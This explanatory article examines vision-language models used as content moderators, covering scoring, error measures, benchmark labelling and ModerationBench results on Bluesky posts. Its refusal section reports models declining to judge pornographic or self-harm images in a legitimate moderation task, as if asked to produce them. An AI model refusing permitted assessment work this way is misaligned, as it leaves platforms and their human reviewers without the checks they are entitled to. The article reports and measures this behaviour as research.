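# Vision-language models as content moderators: reliability, opacity and explanations

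## What moderation asks of a vision-language model

Content moderation means finding posts that break the law or a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Human reviewers do some of this work, and software that sorts posts into fixed categories does much of the rest. In the last few years platforms have added vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and generate text. Some papers call them multimodal large language models. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that judges videos at TikTok, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes another that labels over a million items a day at Pinterest. A platform can tell such a model in ordinary sentences what to look for. It is less clear how far anyone can rely on the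 model's verdicts (the labels it gives to posts, such as "safe" or "unsafe") or on the reasons it gives for them.

### Decisions and policies

Under Article 3(t) of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reprints, moderation includes removing a post, demoting it, cutting off the money it earns, disabling access to it and suspending its author's account. Meta's *Taking action* groups the company's measures on Facebook and Instagram under remove, reduce and inform. Reducing a post means showing it to fewer people, which Meta often does when a post falls just short of the standard for removal. Informing means adding a warning or context. A moderator can therefore allow a post, restrict it or take it down, though many experiments simplify this choice to yes or no.

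A policy is a platform's written rules on what people may post, with definitions, reasons and exceptions. Each policy in Meta's *Community Standards* opens with a rationale. It then lists content that nobody may post, followed by content that needs more context to judge, that stays up behind a warning screen, or that only adults may see. Across its policies, Meta makes exceptions for newsworthy posts after weighing the public interest against the risk of harm.

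Moderation can depend on fine distinctions. Under its *Violent and Graphic Content* policy, Meta removes a video of a dismembered person unless the setting is medical. A photograph of the same thing stays up, as does the medical video, but behind a warning screen and for adults only. The caption can also change the outcome. If it takes pleasure in the suffering, Meta removes the photograph, unless it shows self-defence or medical care. A reviewer therefore needs to see both, because they would leave the photograph up if they saw it alone, and they could not tell what the caption was about without it.

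Facebook's AI researchers built a dataset around this problem, described in *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020). The dataset is old, but later work still relies on it. In the paper's made-up example, the sentence "love the way you smell today" and a photograph of a skunk are each harmless, but the sentence printed over the skunk is an insult. To stop a program from succeeding on the words or the picture alone, the researchers added "benign confounders", which are near-copies of a hateful meme with one part swapped so that the hate disappears. For example, roses might replace the skunk, or the skunk might appear with a plain remark about how skunks smell.

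The team started with more than a million images from public groups in the United States, filtered them down to about 46,000 candidate memes, and rebuilt memes with licensed stock photographs to produce a final set of 10,000. Half the memes in the test set are hateful, so guessing gets 50% right. The best image-only program got about 53%, a text-only program 63%, and the best program that combined images and text 69%. Trained people got 84.7%. None of those programs was a VLM in the present sense, because each gave a score for "hateful" and generated no text.

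### How a VLM arrives at a verdict

The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a common design with three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns them into lists of numbers that capture what is visible. A small network called the merger then compresses each two-by-two block of these lists into one "visual token", a list of the same length that the language model uses internally for a piece of text. The third part is the language model itself, by far the largest part in the bigger versions. The encoder has roughly 400 million parameters, while the biggest language model in the family has 235 billion. The language model receives the visual tokens in one long sequence with the text tokens (words or pieces of words) of the instructions, the policy and the caption, so it can relate the picture to the caption.

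From that sequence the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as the possible next one. The system picks a token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the computation again. Wang and colleagues write the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A vision-language model generates text one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the image and the prompt as well as the preceding tokens. The model produces both verdicts and explanations this way, so whatever it has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next.

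A conventional classifier outputs a fixed row of scores, one for each category its developers chose before training, such as 0.02 for nudity and 0.91 for violence. To add a category or change a definition, they have to collect new labelled examples and retrain the classifier, whereas with a VLM they can edit the prompt.

A model with this flexibility can still give poor verdicts. At TikTok, Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA, an openly available VLM, on 50,000 videos that a filter that uses less compute had flagged as risky. Used zero-shot, meaning with a prompt alone, LLaVA reached a best F1 (a summary of errors, defined below) of 0.31, compared with 0.37 for the conventional classifier. Fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of the task, raised LLaVA's F1 to 0.61. LLaVA is old and small by today's standards, but these results are a good reason not to assume that a model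 that can read a rule can also apply it.

A one-word verdict hides how close the call was. To recover that, the TikTok system looks at the probabilities behind the word. It asks a question that the model must answer with Yes or No, and computes a token score:

token score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" (the post violates the policy) a probability of 0.24 as its next word, "No" 0.56, and all other words a combined 0.20. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", which is 0.24 / 0.80, or 0.30. The platform flags every post that scores at or above a threshold it chooses, so this post would be flagged at a threshold of 0.25 but not at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent posts. In a Meta study, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*,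 Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used a separate batch of labelled posts to set the threshold to meet a chosen target for one kind of error or for the total cost of both.

### Counting errors when violations are rare

In an invented example, a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 200 violate its policy. Prevalence, the share of all posts that really violate, is therefore 2%. The platform's rule is right 95% of the time on both violating and safe posts, so it flags 190 of the 200 violating posts and 5% of the 9,800 safe ones, or 490. Despite this accuracy, 490 of the 680 posts it flags are false alarms.

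Four measures describe this result. The flagging rate is the share of all posts that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, and recall is the share of violating posts that the system flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It stays close to the lower of the two, so a high F1 requires both to be high. Macro-F1 is the average of F1 over several classes. The second column of the table, also with invented numbers, shows a stricter threshold, at which the rule misses more violations but wrongly flags only 1% of the safe posts.

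| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts flagged, of 200 | 190 | 140 |
| Safe posts flagged, of 9,800 | 490 | 98 |
| Flagging rate | 6.8% | 2.4% |
| Precision | 28% | 59% |
| Recall | 95% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |

Accuracy is nearly useless as a measure here, because a rule that never flags anything is right on 98% of posts, while the rule in the left-hand column is right on 95%. The make-up of the test data matters just as much. The left-hand rule's precision rises from 28% to 95% when half the posts in the test set are violations, as in the Hateful Memes test.

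The 2% rate used above is close to the figure in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, in which Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. Large platforms usually count views instead of posts, because some posts reach far more people than others. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) defines the measure as the share of all content views that went to violating content, and Dobi and colleagues use the same definition at Pinterest. Measured this way, the rates for any one policy are far lower. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts violent and graphic content at 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026. That isn't directly comparable with a share of posts, since Meta takes some violating posts down before anyone sees them. Still, if only 0.2% of posts violated, the rule above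 would produce 19 correct flags and 499 false ones.

Meta also reports that its enforcement as a whole, including human reviewers, had a precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. To reach 91% in the invented example and still catch 190 violations, the rule could wrongly flag only about 19 of the 9,800 safe posts, so it would have to be right on 99.8% of them.

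False alarms also spoil the measurement of prevalence itself. Anyone who took the 6.8% flagging rate as an estimate of how many posts violate would be off by a factor of more than three. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for a labeller with recall r that wrongly flags a share f of safe items:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

With the numbers from the example, (6.8% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) recovers the original 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors. Estimating f at 6% when it is really 5% lowers the result to 0.9%. In daily use, Pinterest prefers to leave the main figure uncorrected and monitor r and f over time.

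Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If token scores are well calibrated, about 80 in 100 posts scored 0.8 are violations. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because the score is only a ratio between the probabilities of two words. A platform can still use badly calibrated scores if violating posts tend to score higher than safe ones and it sets the threshold using posts that resemble its real traffic.

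Liu and colleagues, who trained both a text-only model and a VLM, found that setting a threshold on a model's scores becomes difficult when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning usually contains the conclusion already, so the scores pile up near 0 and 1, and few fall in between for a threshold to separate. In one of their tasks, a threshold strict enough for 90% precision left recall at 5%. Recall at the same precision rose to 59% when they had the model give a first label, answer some narrower questions about the post, and then give a final label. In another task, averaging the score over several separately generated chains of reasoning improved results by only three to five percentage points.

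### Where the right answers come from

All these measures compare verdicts with human labels, and good labels take time to collect. According to Liu and colleagues, policy staff first label a few hundred examples themselves, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week. Reviewers also make mistakes and disagree. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that Meta may have two people label the same sample, and calls in a third when they differ.

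The labels also depend on the chosen definition of hate. For the Hateful Memes dataset, Kiela and colleagues counted as hateful a direct or indirect attack on people for characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. Insulting a celebrity for other reasons or attacking a terrorist group did not count, but equating terrorists with an ethnic group did. After four hours of training in this definition, annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts settled the serious disputes, and the team discarded memes on which the experts also disagreed, so the finished dataset has fewer disputed cases than the original material. Even so, a new group of annotators matched the final labels only 84.7% of the time. A model that scores well above that on this dataset may have learned the labelling team's habits as much as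 how to recognise hate.

In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) relabelled 2,030 of these memes because they thought the single label "hateful" mixed up tone and content. They replaced it with two labels, incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude, disrespectful or dismissive tone. Intolerance is content that threatens democracy and pluralism, such as prejudice, calls for segregation, or stereotypes used to disqualify a group. Two experts and one trained non-expert labelled the memes, and the majority decided. The experts agreed well with each other (kappa 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance), but much less with the non-expert (0.37 to 0.42).

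The two labels did not always coincide. Of the memes, 31% were both uncivil and intolerant, 13% were uncivil but tolerant, and 6% were intolerant but civil. The old "hateful" label agreed with "intolerant" on 89% of memes, but it missed most political intolerance. It had been applied to 92% of the memes that the new annotators marked as racist, but to only 35% of the 63 they marked as politically intolerant, such as memes calling for the elimination of political opponents. A high score on Hateful Memes therefore shows that a model can find attacks on identity, but hardly anything about whether it can find political ones.

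Herrmann and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open VLMs on either the old label or the new ones and counted both kinds of error. They also ran GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, zero-shot.

| Model | Label to detect | Harmless memes flagged | Harmful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | hateful | 1% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | intolerant | 9% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | hateful | 4% | 58% |
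| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | intolerant | 9% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | hateful | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | intolerant | 21% | 16% |

When trained on the old label, the small models missed most hateful memes and almost never flagged a harmless one. With the finer labels, the gap between the two error rates shrank from 0.74 to 0.42 for LLaVA and from 0.54 to 0.28 for Qwen. GPT-5.1 was close to balanced on both tasks but tended to flag slightly too much.

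The comparison is weaker than it looks, because "hateful" and "intolerant" are different targets. The models may have improved, or the new target may be one on which they hesitate less. In a fairer test, the researchers trained the models on old and new labels together and tested them on "hateful" alone. Accuracy rose from 73% to 76% for LLaVA and from 77% to 82% for Qwen. That points the same way, but a five-point gain could be luck, because the test set held only 407 memes and Qwen's validation accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in repeated training runs on the old label.

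A platform is sometimes better off with unbalanced error rates. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts with 200 violations, moving from LLaVA's error rates in the first row of the table to those in the second would catch 96 violating posts instead of 50, but would wrongly flag 882 safe posts instead of 98. The increase in wrongly flagged posts would probably be smaller on a real platform, because many of the harmless memes in this dataset are confounders that annotators built to resemble hateful ones.

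## Giving the model a written policy

The simplest way to make a VLM apply a platform's policy is to paste the policy into the prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested this on Bluesky, which publishes its moderation labels. They labelled about 4,000 posts by hand to build a benchmark called ModerationBench, then ran twelve VLMs on it with shorter and longer versions of the policy.

### The parts of a moderation prompt

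The researchers begin their prompt by asking the model to act as an expert content moderator for a social media platform and to decide whether a post needs moderation and under which label. They also tell it that the policy, the post and the format for the answer will follow.

The policy comes next, as a list of labels with codes. S1 stands for pornography, S8 for rudeness and S9 for threats, and each has a one-sentence rule. S10 covers unsafe posts that fit none of the other labels, and S0 means that the post needs no moderation. Then come the post's text and images. The prompt ends with instructions for answering. The model has to pick the single best label, use S10 only as a last resort, rate its confidence from 1 to 5, and return nothing but a short record such as this:

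`{"PREDICTED_CATEGORY_ID": "S8", "CONFIDENCE_SCORE": 4}`

A program can read that record and look up what to do with a post labelled S8. If the model could answer in its own words, it might call a post "somewhat offensive", which matches no label, so the program couldn't act on it. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The system always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same verdict.

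The prompt warns the model that a post may need a label even if Bluesky allows it. By default, Bluesky hides posts labelled as pornography or rudeness, puts a warning in front of sexually suggestive ones, and still shows those labelled as nudity (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*). An "unsafe" post in ModerationBench is therefore one that needs a Bluesky label, not necessarily one that should be removed. The scores depend only on whether the model correctly classifies posts as safe or unsafe, so a model that labels pornography as nudity doesn't lower its score.

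### Definitions, reasons and detailed rules

Majumdar and colleagues divided the policy into three layers: label definitions (242 words), reasons (1,574 words) and detailed rules (1,198 words). The definition of rudeness, for example, covers crude language and disrespectful comments "without constructive purpose". The reasons are Bluesky's Community Guidelines, which set out principles such as safety and respect for others, and kinds of expression that Bluesky protects, such as journalism and stories of recovery. The detailed rules explain what falls under each label and what doesn't. The researchers tested the definitions alone, with either of the other layers, and with both.

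A literal reader who had only the definition would flag a post in which someone swears at a broken printer, because it contains crude language and serves no constructive purpose. The guidelines on harassment and respect don't clearly settle the case. The detailed rules allow the post because they permit crude language about a situation, an object or an experience.

The detailed rules that the researchers tested are a plausible reconstruction, because Bluesky keeps the rules its moderators use private. Bluesky relies on Hive, a commercial image classifier, for most sexual and graphic images, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet, a language model, turn Hive's documentation of its categories into policy points. Human moderators apply the labels for rudeness, intolerance and threats, and for those the researchers borrowed phrases from Bluesky's transparency report.

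Bluesky's policy is also short. Its three layers total 3,014 words, compared with 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta by the same count. Success with Bluesky's rules doesn't guarantee that a model could keep track of Meta's, which are nearly nine times as long, especially since two of the best models each left about half of Bluesky's 177 rules unquoted when asked to quote the rules behind their verdicts.

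### The posts and their labels

The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from March to December 2025, along with 11.9 million labels that Bluesky had applied. They drew four sets of about 1,000 posts each.

| Set | How the researchers chose the posts | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Evenly across the months, from all public posts | 2.7% |
| Moderated | From posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced across nine labels | 83.7% |
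| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts that most resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | From 194 verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and similar bodies | 0% |

To find the near-moderated posts, they used a model that turns each post into a list of 2,048 numbers, so posts with similar content get similar lists. For each moderated post, they searched 40 million posts for the closest match without a Bluesky label.

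Two of the authors judged every post separately, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. After a trial run on 100 posts, they wrote down how to handle borderline cases such as artistic nudity, figurative violent language and political criticism. Their Cohen's kappa was a high 0.813 over all four sets, but that average includes the safe posts, on which they never disagreed. They initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they ended up calling unsafe, so kappa on the random set alone can't have been much above 0.6. None of the annotators was a professional moderator.

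The benchmark is also a weaker test of reading pictures and words together than its format suggests. The annotators called a post unsafe if either the text or the image broke a rule on its own, so they weren't looking for cases like the skunk meme, where only the combination offends. Most of the random posts probably have no picture, since Hugging Face's *ModerationBench* lists only 320 media files for the 1,000 posts.

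### Why more rules mean fewer flags

With only the label definitions, the models flagged far more random posts than the annotators did. The detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 for every model, by about a quarter in the best cases. The reasons lowered flagging for most models, but not for Gemma 3 or Mistral. When the prompt already contained the detailed rules, adding the reasons made some models flag slightly more.

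Models probably find fewer violations under the detailed rules than under label definitions alone because the rules include exceptions for exaggeration, dark humour and harsh political argument. A label definition covers only what to catch, so a model that finds a swear word in the post and "crude language" in the policy has no grounds for letting the post through. Some of the detailed rules work in the other direction (visible underwear counts as sexually suggestive, for instance), but the sample was mostly text, so the exceptions for language probably matter more. The researchers didn't test the exceptions separately from the other details, so this explanation is unproven.

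A small share of the verdicts produced this effect. Gemma 4 gave 95% of random posts the same verdict, safe or unsafe, under every version of the policy, and Qwen3.5 did so for 96%. The verdict varied for the other 40 or 50 posts in 1,000, which is more than the number of real violations.

Part of the improvement may come from the detailed rules matching the annotators' written guidance. The guidance treated humour, fictional violence and swearing at nobody in particular as safe, and the rules contain much the same exceptions. A model given these rules therefore gets a description of how this team separates safe content from unsafe. A platform would want that if its own written rules match what its reviewers do. If they don't match, a longer prompt would probably help less.

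### Hits and misses on random posts

With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did best on random posts, with an F1 of 0.60. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download, both reached 0.52, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at 0.41. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. The counts in the table were calculated from the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues published.

| System | F1 | Violations found, of 24 | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
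|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.52 | 15 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| Bluesky | 0.22 | 3 | 0 |

The annotators found 27 violations, but the published scores are consistent with models being tested on 24. This is most likely because the researchers didn't evaluate models on video posts, which the dataset includes, according to Hugging Face's *ModerationBench* page. If Gemini did equally well on all 27 violations, it would find about 18 and wrongly flag about 15 safe posts, while Bluesky's system would find about 3 and wrongly flag none.

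With so few violations, each one changes recall by four percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for Gemini's recall runs from 47% to 82%, and for Bluesky's from 4% to 31%. The intervals don't overlap, so we can be confident that Gemini finds more violations. The order of the VLMs is much less certain. Each found between 14 and 16 violations, and Gemini's lead over Gemma comes entirely from nine fewer false alarms among more than 900 safe posts. The order could easily change with another sample of 1,000 posts.

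Bluesky's score is just as fragile. Singh and colleagues, whose team overlaps with the benchmark's, audited Bluesky's system on what appears to be the same random sample and counted 6 of the 27 violations as caught. That count would raise Bluesky's F1 to 0.36, making Gemini's score less than twice as high instead of nearly three times as high.

The audit also helps explain why Bluesky misses so many violations. Software applies some of Bluesky's labels, mainly those for sexual and graphic images, and human moderators apply others, such as those for rudeness and threats. The software caught 6 of the 10 violations it was responsible for. The moderators caught none of the other 17, but they usually see a post only after somebody reports it. A VLM that reads every post will therefore find more rudeness than moderators who never see most posts, even if the moderators have better judgement.

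F1 also doesn't show how the two systems' errors differ. According to its transparency report, Bluesky had 1.41 billion new posts in 2025, or nearly 3.9 million a day. At the rates in the table, Gemini would correctly flag about 60,000 posts a day and wrongly flag about 50,000. That may be acceptable if a person checks each flag, or if the only result is a label that readers can ignore. If the system hides flagged posts automatically, Bluesky may well prefer to miss more violations in exchange for fewer wrong flags.

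### Posts that resemble earlier violations

On the near-moderated posts, Gemini reached an F1 of 0.83, Gemma 0.81, GPT-5.6 0.79 and Qwen 0.77. Bluesky's system necessarily scored zero, because the researchers chose only posts that it had left unlabelled. The results do show that Bluesky misses many violations even among posts that closely resemble ones it has already caught, and that VLMs with a written policy can find 84% to 88% of those violations.

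Gemini's precision was 80% on these posts and 55% on random ones, mainly because violations are much more common among these posts. But it wrongly flagged about 11% of the safe posts in this set, compared with just over 1% in the random set.

The moderated set is of little use for comparing the systems. All four VLMs scored 0.92 and Bluesky 0.91, but a program that flagged every post would also score 0.91, because 84% of the set is unsafe. None of the four VLMs flagged any of the safe posts, but these were fairly easy to get right because they came from verified institutions, which seldom post borderline content.

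Singh and colleagues studied why Bluesky's software misses images that resemble ones it has caught. Hive gives each image scores for more than a hundred visual categories, and a program called Automod compares some of those scores with fixed thresholds. For example, it applies the self-harm label when the score for self-harm is at least 0.96. The researchers ran Automod's public code on 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, and it flagged 93% of them, so the code approximates the real system reasonably well. They then ran it on 336 similar images that Bluesky had not labelled. It left 289 unflagged, and annotators judged 36 of those unsafe.

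For 22 of the 36 images, Hive gave a relevant category a fairly high score, but one below the threshold. For the other 14, the high scores were all in categories that no rule used, such as visible cleavage. Bluesky could catch some of these images without a VLM by lowering thresholds or adding rules, though it would also flag more safe images.

### Speed and cost

A longer policy gives the model more text to process with every post, but processing input takes little compute compared with generating output. On a single Nvidia H200, a high-end data-centre chip, Gemma 4 handled about 61 posts with text and an image per minute when the prompt held only the label definitions, and about 49 with the full policy.

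The effect of writing on response time is clearer in Qwen3-VL, because it comes in one version that answers at once and another that writes out its reasoning first. With the full policy, the direct version took 0.34 seconds for a post with text and an image, while the reasoning version took 3.2 seconds. The full policy added only 0.06 seconds to the direct version's time but nearly doubled the reasoning version's.

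Running the whole benchmark with all three layers of the policy cost $41 for Gemini 3.5 and $63 for GPT-5.6, or about 1.0 and 1.6 cents a post. With the definitions alone, it cost $26 for Gemini and $17 for GPT-5.6. Adding the third layer to the definitions and detailed rules lowered Gemini's cost from $48 to $41, because the model reasoned less before answering.

At these prices, having Gemini check every post that Bluesky users wrote in 2025 would cost roughly $14 million. The real figure would probably be lower, because the benchmark contains a larger share of images than Bluesky does. Gemma would need about 55 H200 chips running continuously, and more at busy times. Majumdar and colleagues measured speed on a stored set of posts, so they can't say how either model would perform on a live stream.

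### Models trained for safety screening

Companies also offer models fine-tuned to recognise unsafe content. Majumdar and colleagues tried two, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Mistral's Shieldstral.

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta made by pruning a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuning the result, according to Replicate's *llama guard 4 12b*. It takes text and images, answers "safe" or "unsafe", and names the categories violated. NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b* describes its main purpose as screening what people send to an AI application and what the application sends back, using hazard categories from the industry group MLCommons. This differs somewhat from moderating social media, where the model might have to judge a rude reply to a stranger on Bluesky.

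*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, designed for policies that change. It turns moderation into a series of yes-or-no questions. The operator supplies an instruction, a question (such as whether the content promotes violence) and the content itself, and the model returns a token score. Much of the training paired the same content with different questions, so that the model would answer the question instead of reacting to anything unpleasant. A description of a kidnapping, for instance, should get a "no" if the question is about physical violence.

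The table compares both models with general-purpose models from the same families. "Own" means that Llama Guard used its built-in categories.

| Model | Policy | Random posts flagged | Violations found, of 24 | F1, random | F1, near-moderated | Safe set flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Own | 11.5% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 12 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
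| Llama 4 | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 20 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 23 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 7.3% |
| Mistral | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 21 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.6% |

With the new policy, Llama Guard flagged less than a third as many posts from the verified institutions as before, and it found two more violations in the random set. But it still missed half the violations, and it often let through nudity and targeted insults even though the prompt defined both as grounds for a label. Llama 4, with the same policy, found 20 of the 24 violations. Training on one fixed list of harms seems to have made Llama Guard harder to steer with a different one. Its size could also explain the difference, since pruning made it smaller than the model it came from.

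Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It missed only one violation but flagged a third of all random posts. Some of these flags may be due to how the researchers used it. They asked it ten questions about each post, one for each harmful label, and counted the post as unsafe if any answer scored above 0.5. If each question wrongly flagged 4% of safe posts, independently of the others, the ten together would wrongly flag about 34% of safe posts (1 − 0.96¹⁰). A platform could raise the threshold, but the researchers kept the default. They also put Bluesky's entire policy in the instruction field, which in the training data held only a brief description of the task and how strict to be.

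The comparison with Mistral is also doubtful. Majumdar and colleagues describe Mistral as Shieldstral's base model, but both general-purpose Mistral models on their list have 24 billion parameters, while Calvi and colleagues built Shieldstral from one with 3 billion. The gap between Mistral and Shieldstral in the table may reflect size as much as training.

Shieldstral scored far better in Calvi and colleagues' own tests, averaging an F1 of 0.838 on three sets of images and reaching 0.913 on a text-only test whose categories differed from those in its training. Much of the difference from the Bluesky result comes from the share of violations in the data. On the validation data for the text-only test, an untrained version of the model that never flagged anything was right 37.8% of the time, so about 62% of the items must have been violations. With that share of violations, the error rates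 that gave Shieldstral an F1 of 0.13 on random Bluesky posts would give it about 0.89.

### When models refuse to judge

A written policy doesn't help if the model refuses to assess the post. Developers train many VLMs to avoid sexual or violent material, and some of these models refuse to judge such material, as if they had been asked to produce it.

In *VMODA*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked four VLMs directly whether images broke a rule. On a set in which half the images were pornographic, refusals caused 71% of DeepSeek-VL's errors and 77% of MiniCPM-V's. Both models were right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. LLaVA almost never refused on these images and GPT-4o never did, which the researchers attributed to the prompt asking only for a judgement. Refusals were much rarer on hateful and harmful memes, except from LLaVA, whose refusals caused 8% and 18% of its errors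 on two sets. All four models are old, but the differences between them show that refusal depends heavily on how a developer trained its model.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can also block a request before the model answers. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) left closed reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series out of the hateful-meme comparison in *ExPO-HM* because the company's servers blocked more than 30% of their requests.

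Refusals were much less common in ModerationBench. The open-weight models judged every post when they had the written policy. Gemini refused 0.1% to 0.2% of posts in some tests, and up to 0.7% of the moderated set, but its refusal rate rose to 11.4% when the researchers added examples of earlier violations to the prompt. Google's filter blocked these requests before Gemini generated anything, possibly because the examples were explicit. GPT-5.6 refused nothing, even with the examples.

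Even a low refusal rate can be a problem, because the refusals are not spread evenly. Most of Gemini's refusals were for sexual images and depictions of self-harm, which are among the posts a platform most needs to check. If the platform treats a refusal as "safe", those posts stay up. If it treats a refusal as "unsafe", it may take down medical images and artistic nudes along with the pornography. It can also send the refused posts to human reviewers, who have to look at much of the worst material.

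## Giving the model past decisions as examples

A platform can also show a VLM how it has judged earlier posts by including them in the prompt with their labels, followed by the new post. The model then has to infer the platform's standard from the examples. This is called in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to its weights. If one example is an insult aimed at another user, labelled "rude", and another is a post swearing at a broken printer, labelled "safe", the model should conclude that the target matters more than the words.

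Majumdar and colleagues compare written policies to civil law, in which judges apply a code, and examples to common law, in which they follow earlier rulings. Outsiders can collect Bluesky's moderation decisions without knowing its written policy, but some of those decisions are mistakes. At the error rate in ModerationBench's moderated set, a prompt with 90 labelled posts would contain about 15 that the annotators would have let through.

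### Choosing the examples

For each of Bluesky's nine harmful labels, the researchers put ten posts with that label into the prompt. They added ten safe posts from verified institutions, and made sure that no example was also a test post. They compared three ways of choosing:

- **Random:** ten posts drawn by chance from those with the label.
- **Typical:** the ten posts whose content, expressed as a list of numbers, lies closest to the average for the label.
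- **Similar:** the ten posts with the label that most resemble the new post.

Every new post gets the same set of examples if they are random or typical, but the system has to build a new set for each post if it uses examples similar to that post.

A hundred posts with pictures make a very long prompt, so the researchers kept only the label definitions from the written policy and left out its reasons and detailed rules. Their results therefore compare examples with those reasons and rules, but do not show whether a platform would do better with both.

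The prompt was still too long for the open-weight models, so the researchers split each check for these models into three calls: one for sexual content, one for graphic images and self-harm, and one for rudeness, intolerance and threats. A post counted as unsafe if any call flagged it. This gave each open-weight model three chances to flag a safe post by mistake, which puts it at a disadvantage against Gemini and GPT-5.6.

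### Results with typical examples

Typical examples worked best for most models. The table compares using typical examples with using the full written policy on the random Bluesky posts. As before, the counts were calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Guidance | F1 | Violations found, of 24 | Safe posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | Policy | 0.60 | 16 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 | Examples | 0.59 | 16 | 14 |
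| Gemma 4 | Policy | 0.52 | 16 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 0.47 | 22 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 | Policy | 0.41 | 14 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 | Examples | 0.42 | 21 | 56 |

Gemini's results with the two kinds of guidance differ by one false alarm. GPT-5.6 also has nearly the same F1 with both, but with the examples, it found seven more violations and wrongly flagged 25 more safe posts. Gemma changed in the same way. Only about one in five of the extra flags was correct.

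Other open-weight models did much worse. Qwen3.5 flagged 3.4% of random posts under the written policy and 21.8% with typical examples. Even if those flags included all 24 violations, its F1 would be only 0.20, down from 0.52. Llama 4 went from flagging 6.7% of posts to 23.1%, which caps its F1 at 0.19, down from 0.44. The three calls per post may explain some of the increase, but Gemma 4 was also called three times per post and flagged only 7.1%.

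On the moderated set, Gemma 4 gave 82% of posts the same label with the examples as with the policy. It called 27 posts safe under the policy but unsafe with the examples. The annotators judged 22 of these safe, including mild insults such as "You're going to hell" and arguments about politics and gender identity. The examples corrected the label on the other five, including a political post full of slurs.

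### Why similar examples did worse

In ModerationBench, the past decisions most similar to the post being judged were the least useful examples. Together, the ten models wrongly flagged 13.6% of the safe random posts with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar ones. Gemma 3 flagged more than half of all random posts when it had similar examples. Gemini was the exception and stayed below 6% with every kind of example.

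The label "rude" accounts for about half of the increase. The models wrongly applied it 523 times with typical examples and 1,247 times with similar ones. Sexual labels also became more common. Gemma 3 wrongly called 30 posts sexually suggestive with typical examples and 176 with similar ones.

Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the models were matching superficial words and visual features. The choice of safe examples probably made this worse. Suppose someone writes "this bloody weather". The search finds ten rude posts with similar swearing, but its ten safe posts come from newspapers, universities and similar sources, which seldom swear. The model therefore sees swear words only under the label "rude", even though the detailed rules allow harmless swearing.

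Posts that a moderator had read and decided to leave alone would be better examples of safe content. Bluesky's public labels don't identify these, because an unlabeled post may be fine, or it may be one no moderator has seen.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. With similar examples, Llama 4 also flagged 30.9% of the posts from verified institutions, compared with 2.0% under the written policy. For those posts, the prompt did contain close safe precedents, because the safe examples came from the same group of accounts.

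### What the examples cost

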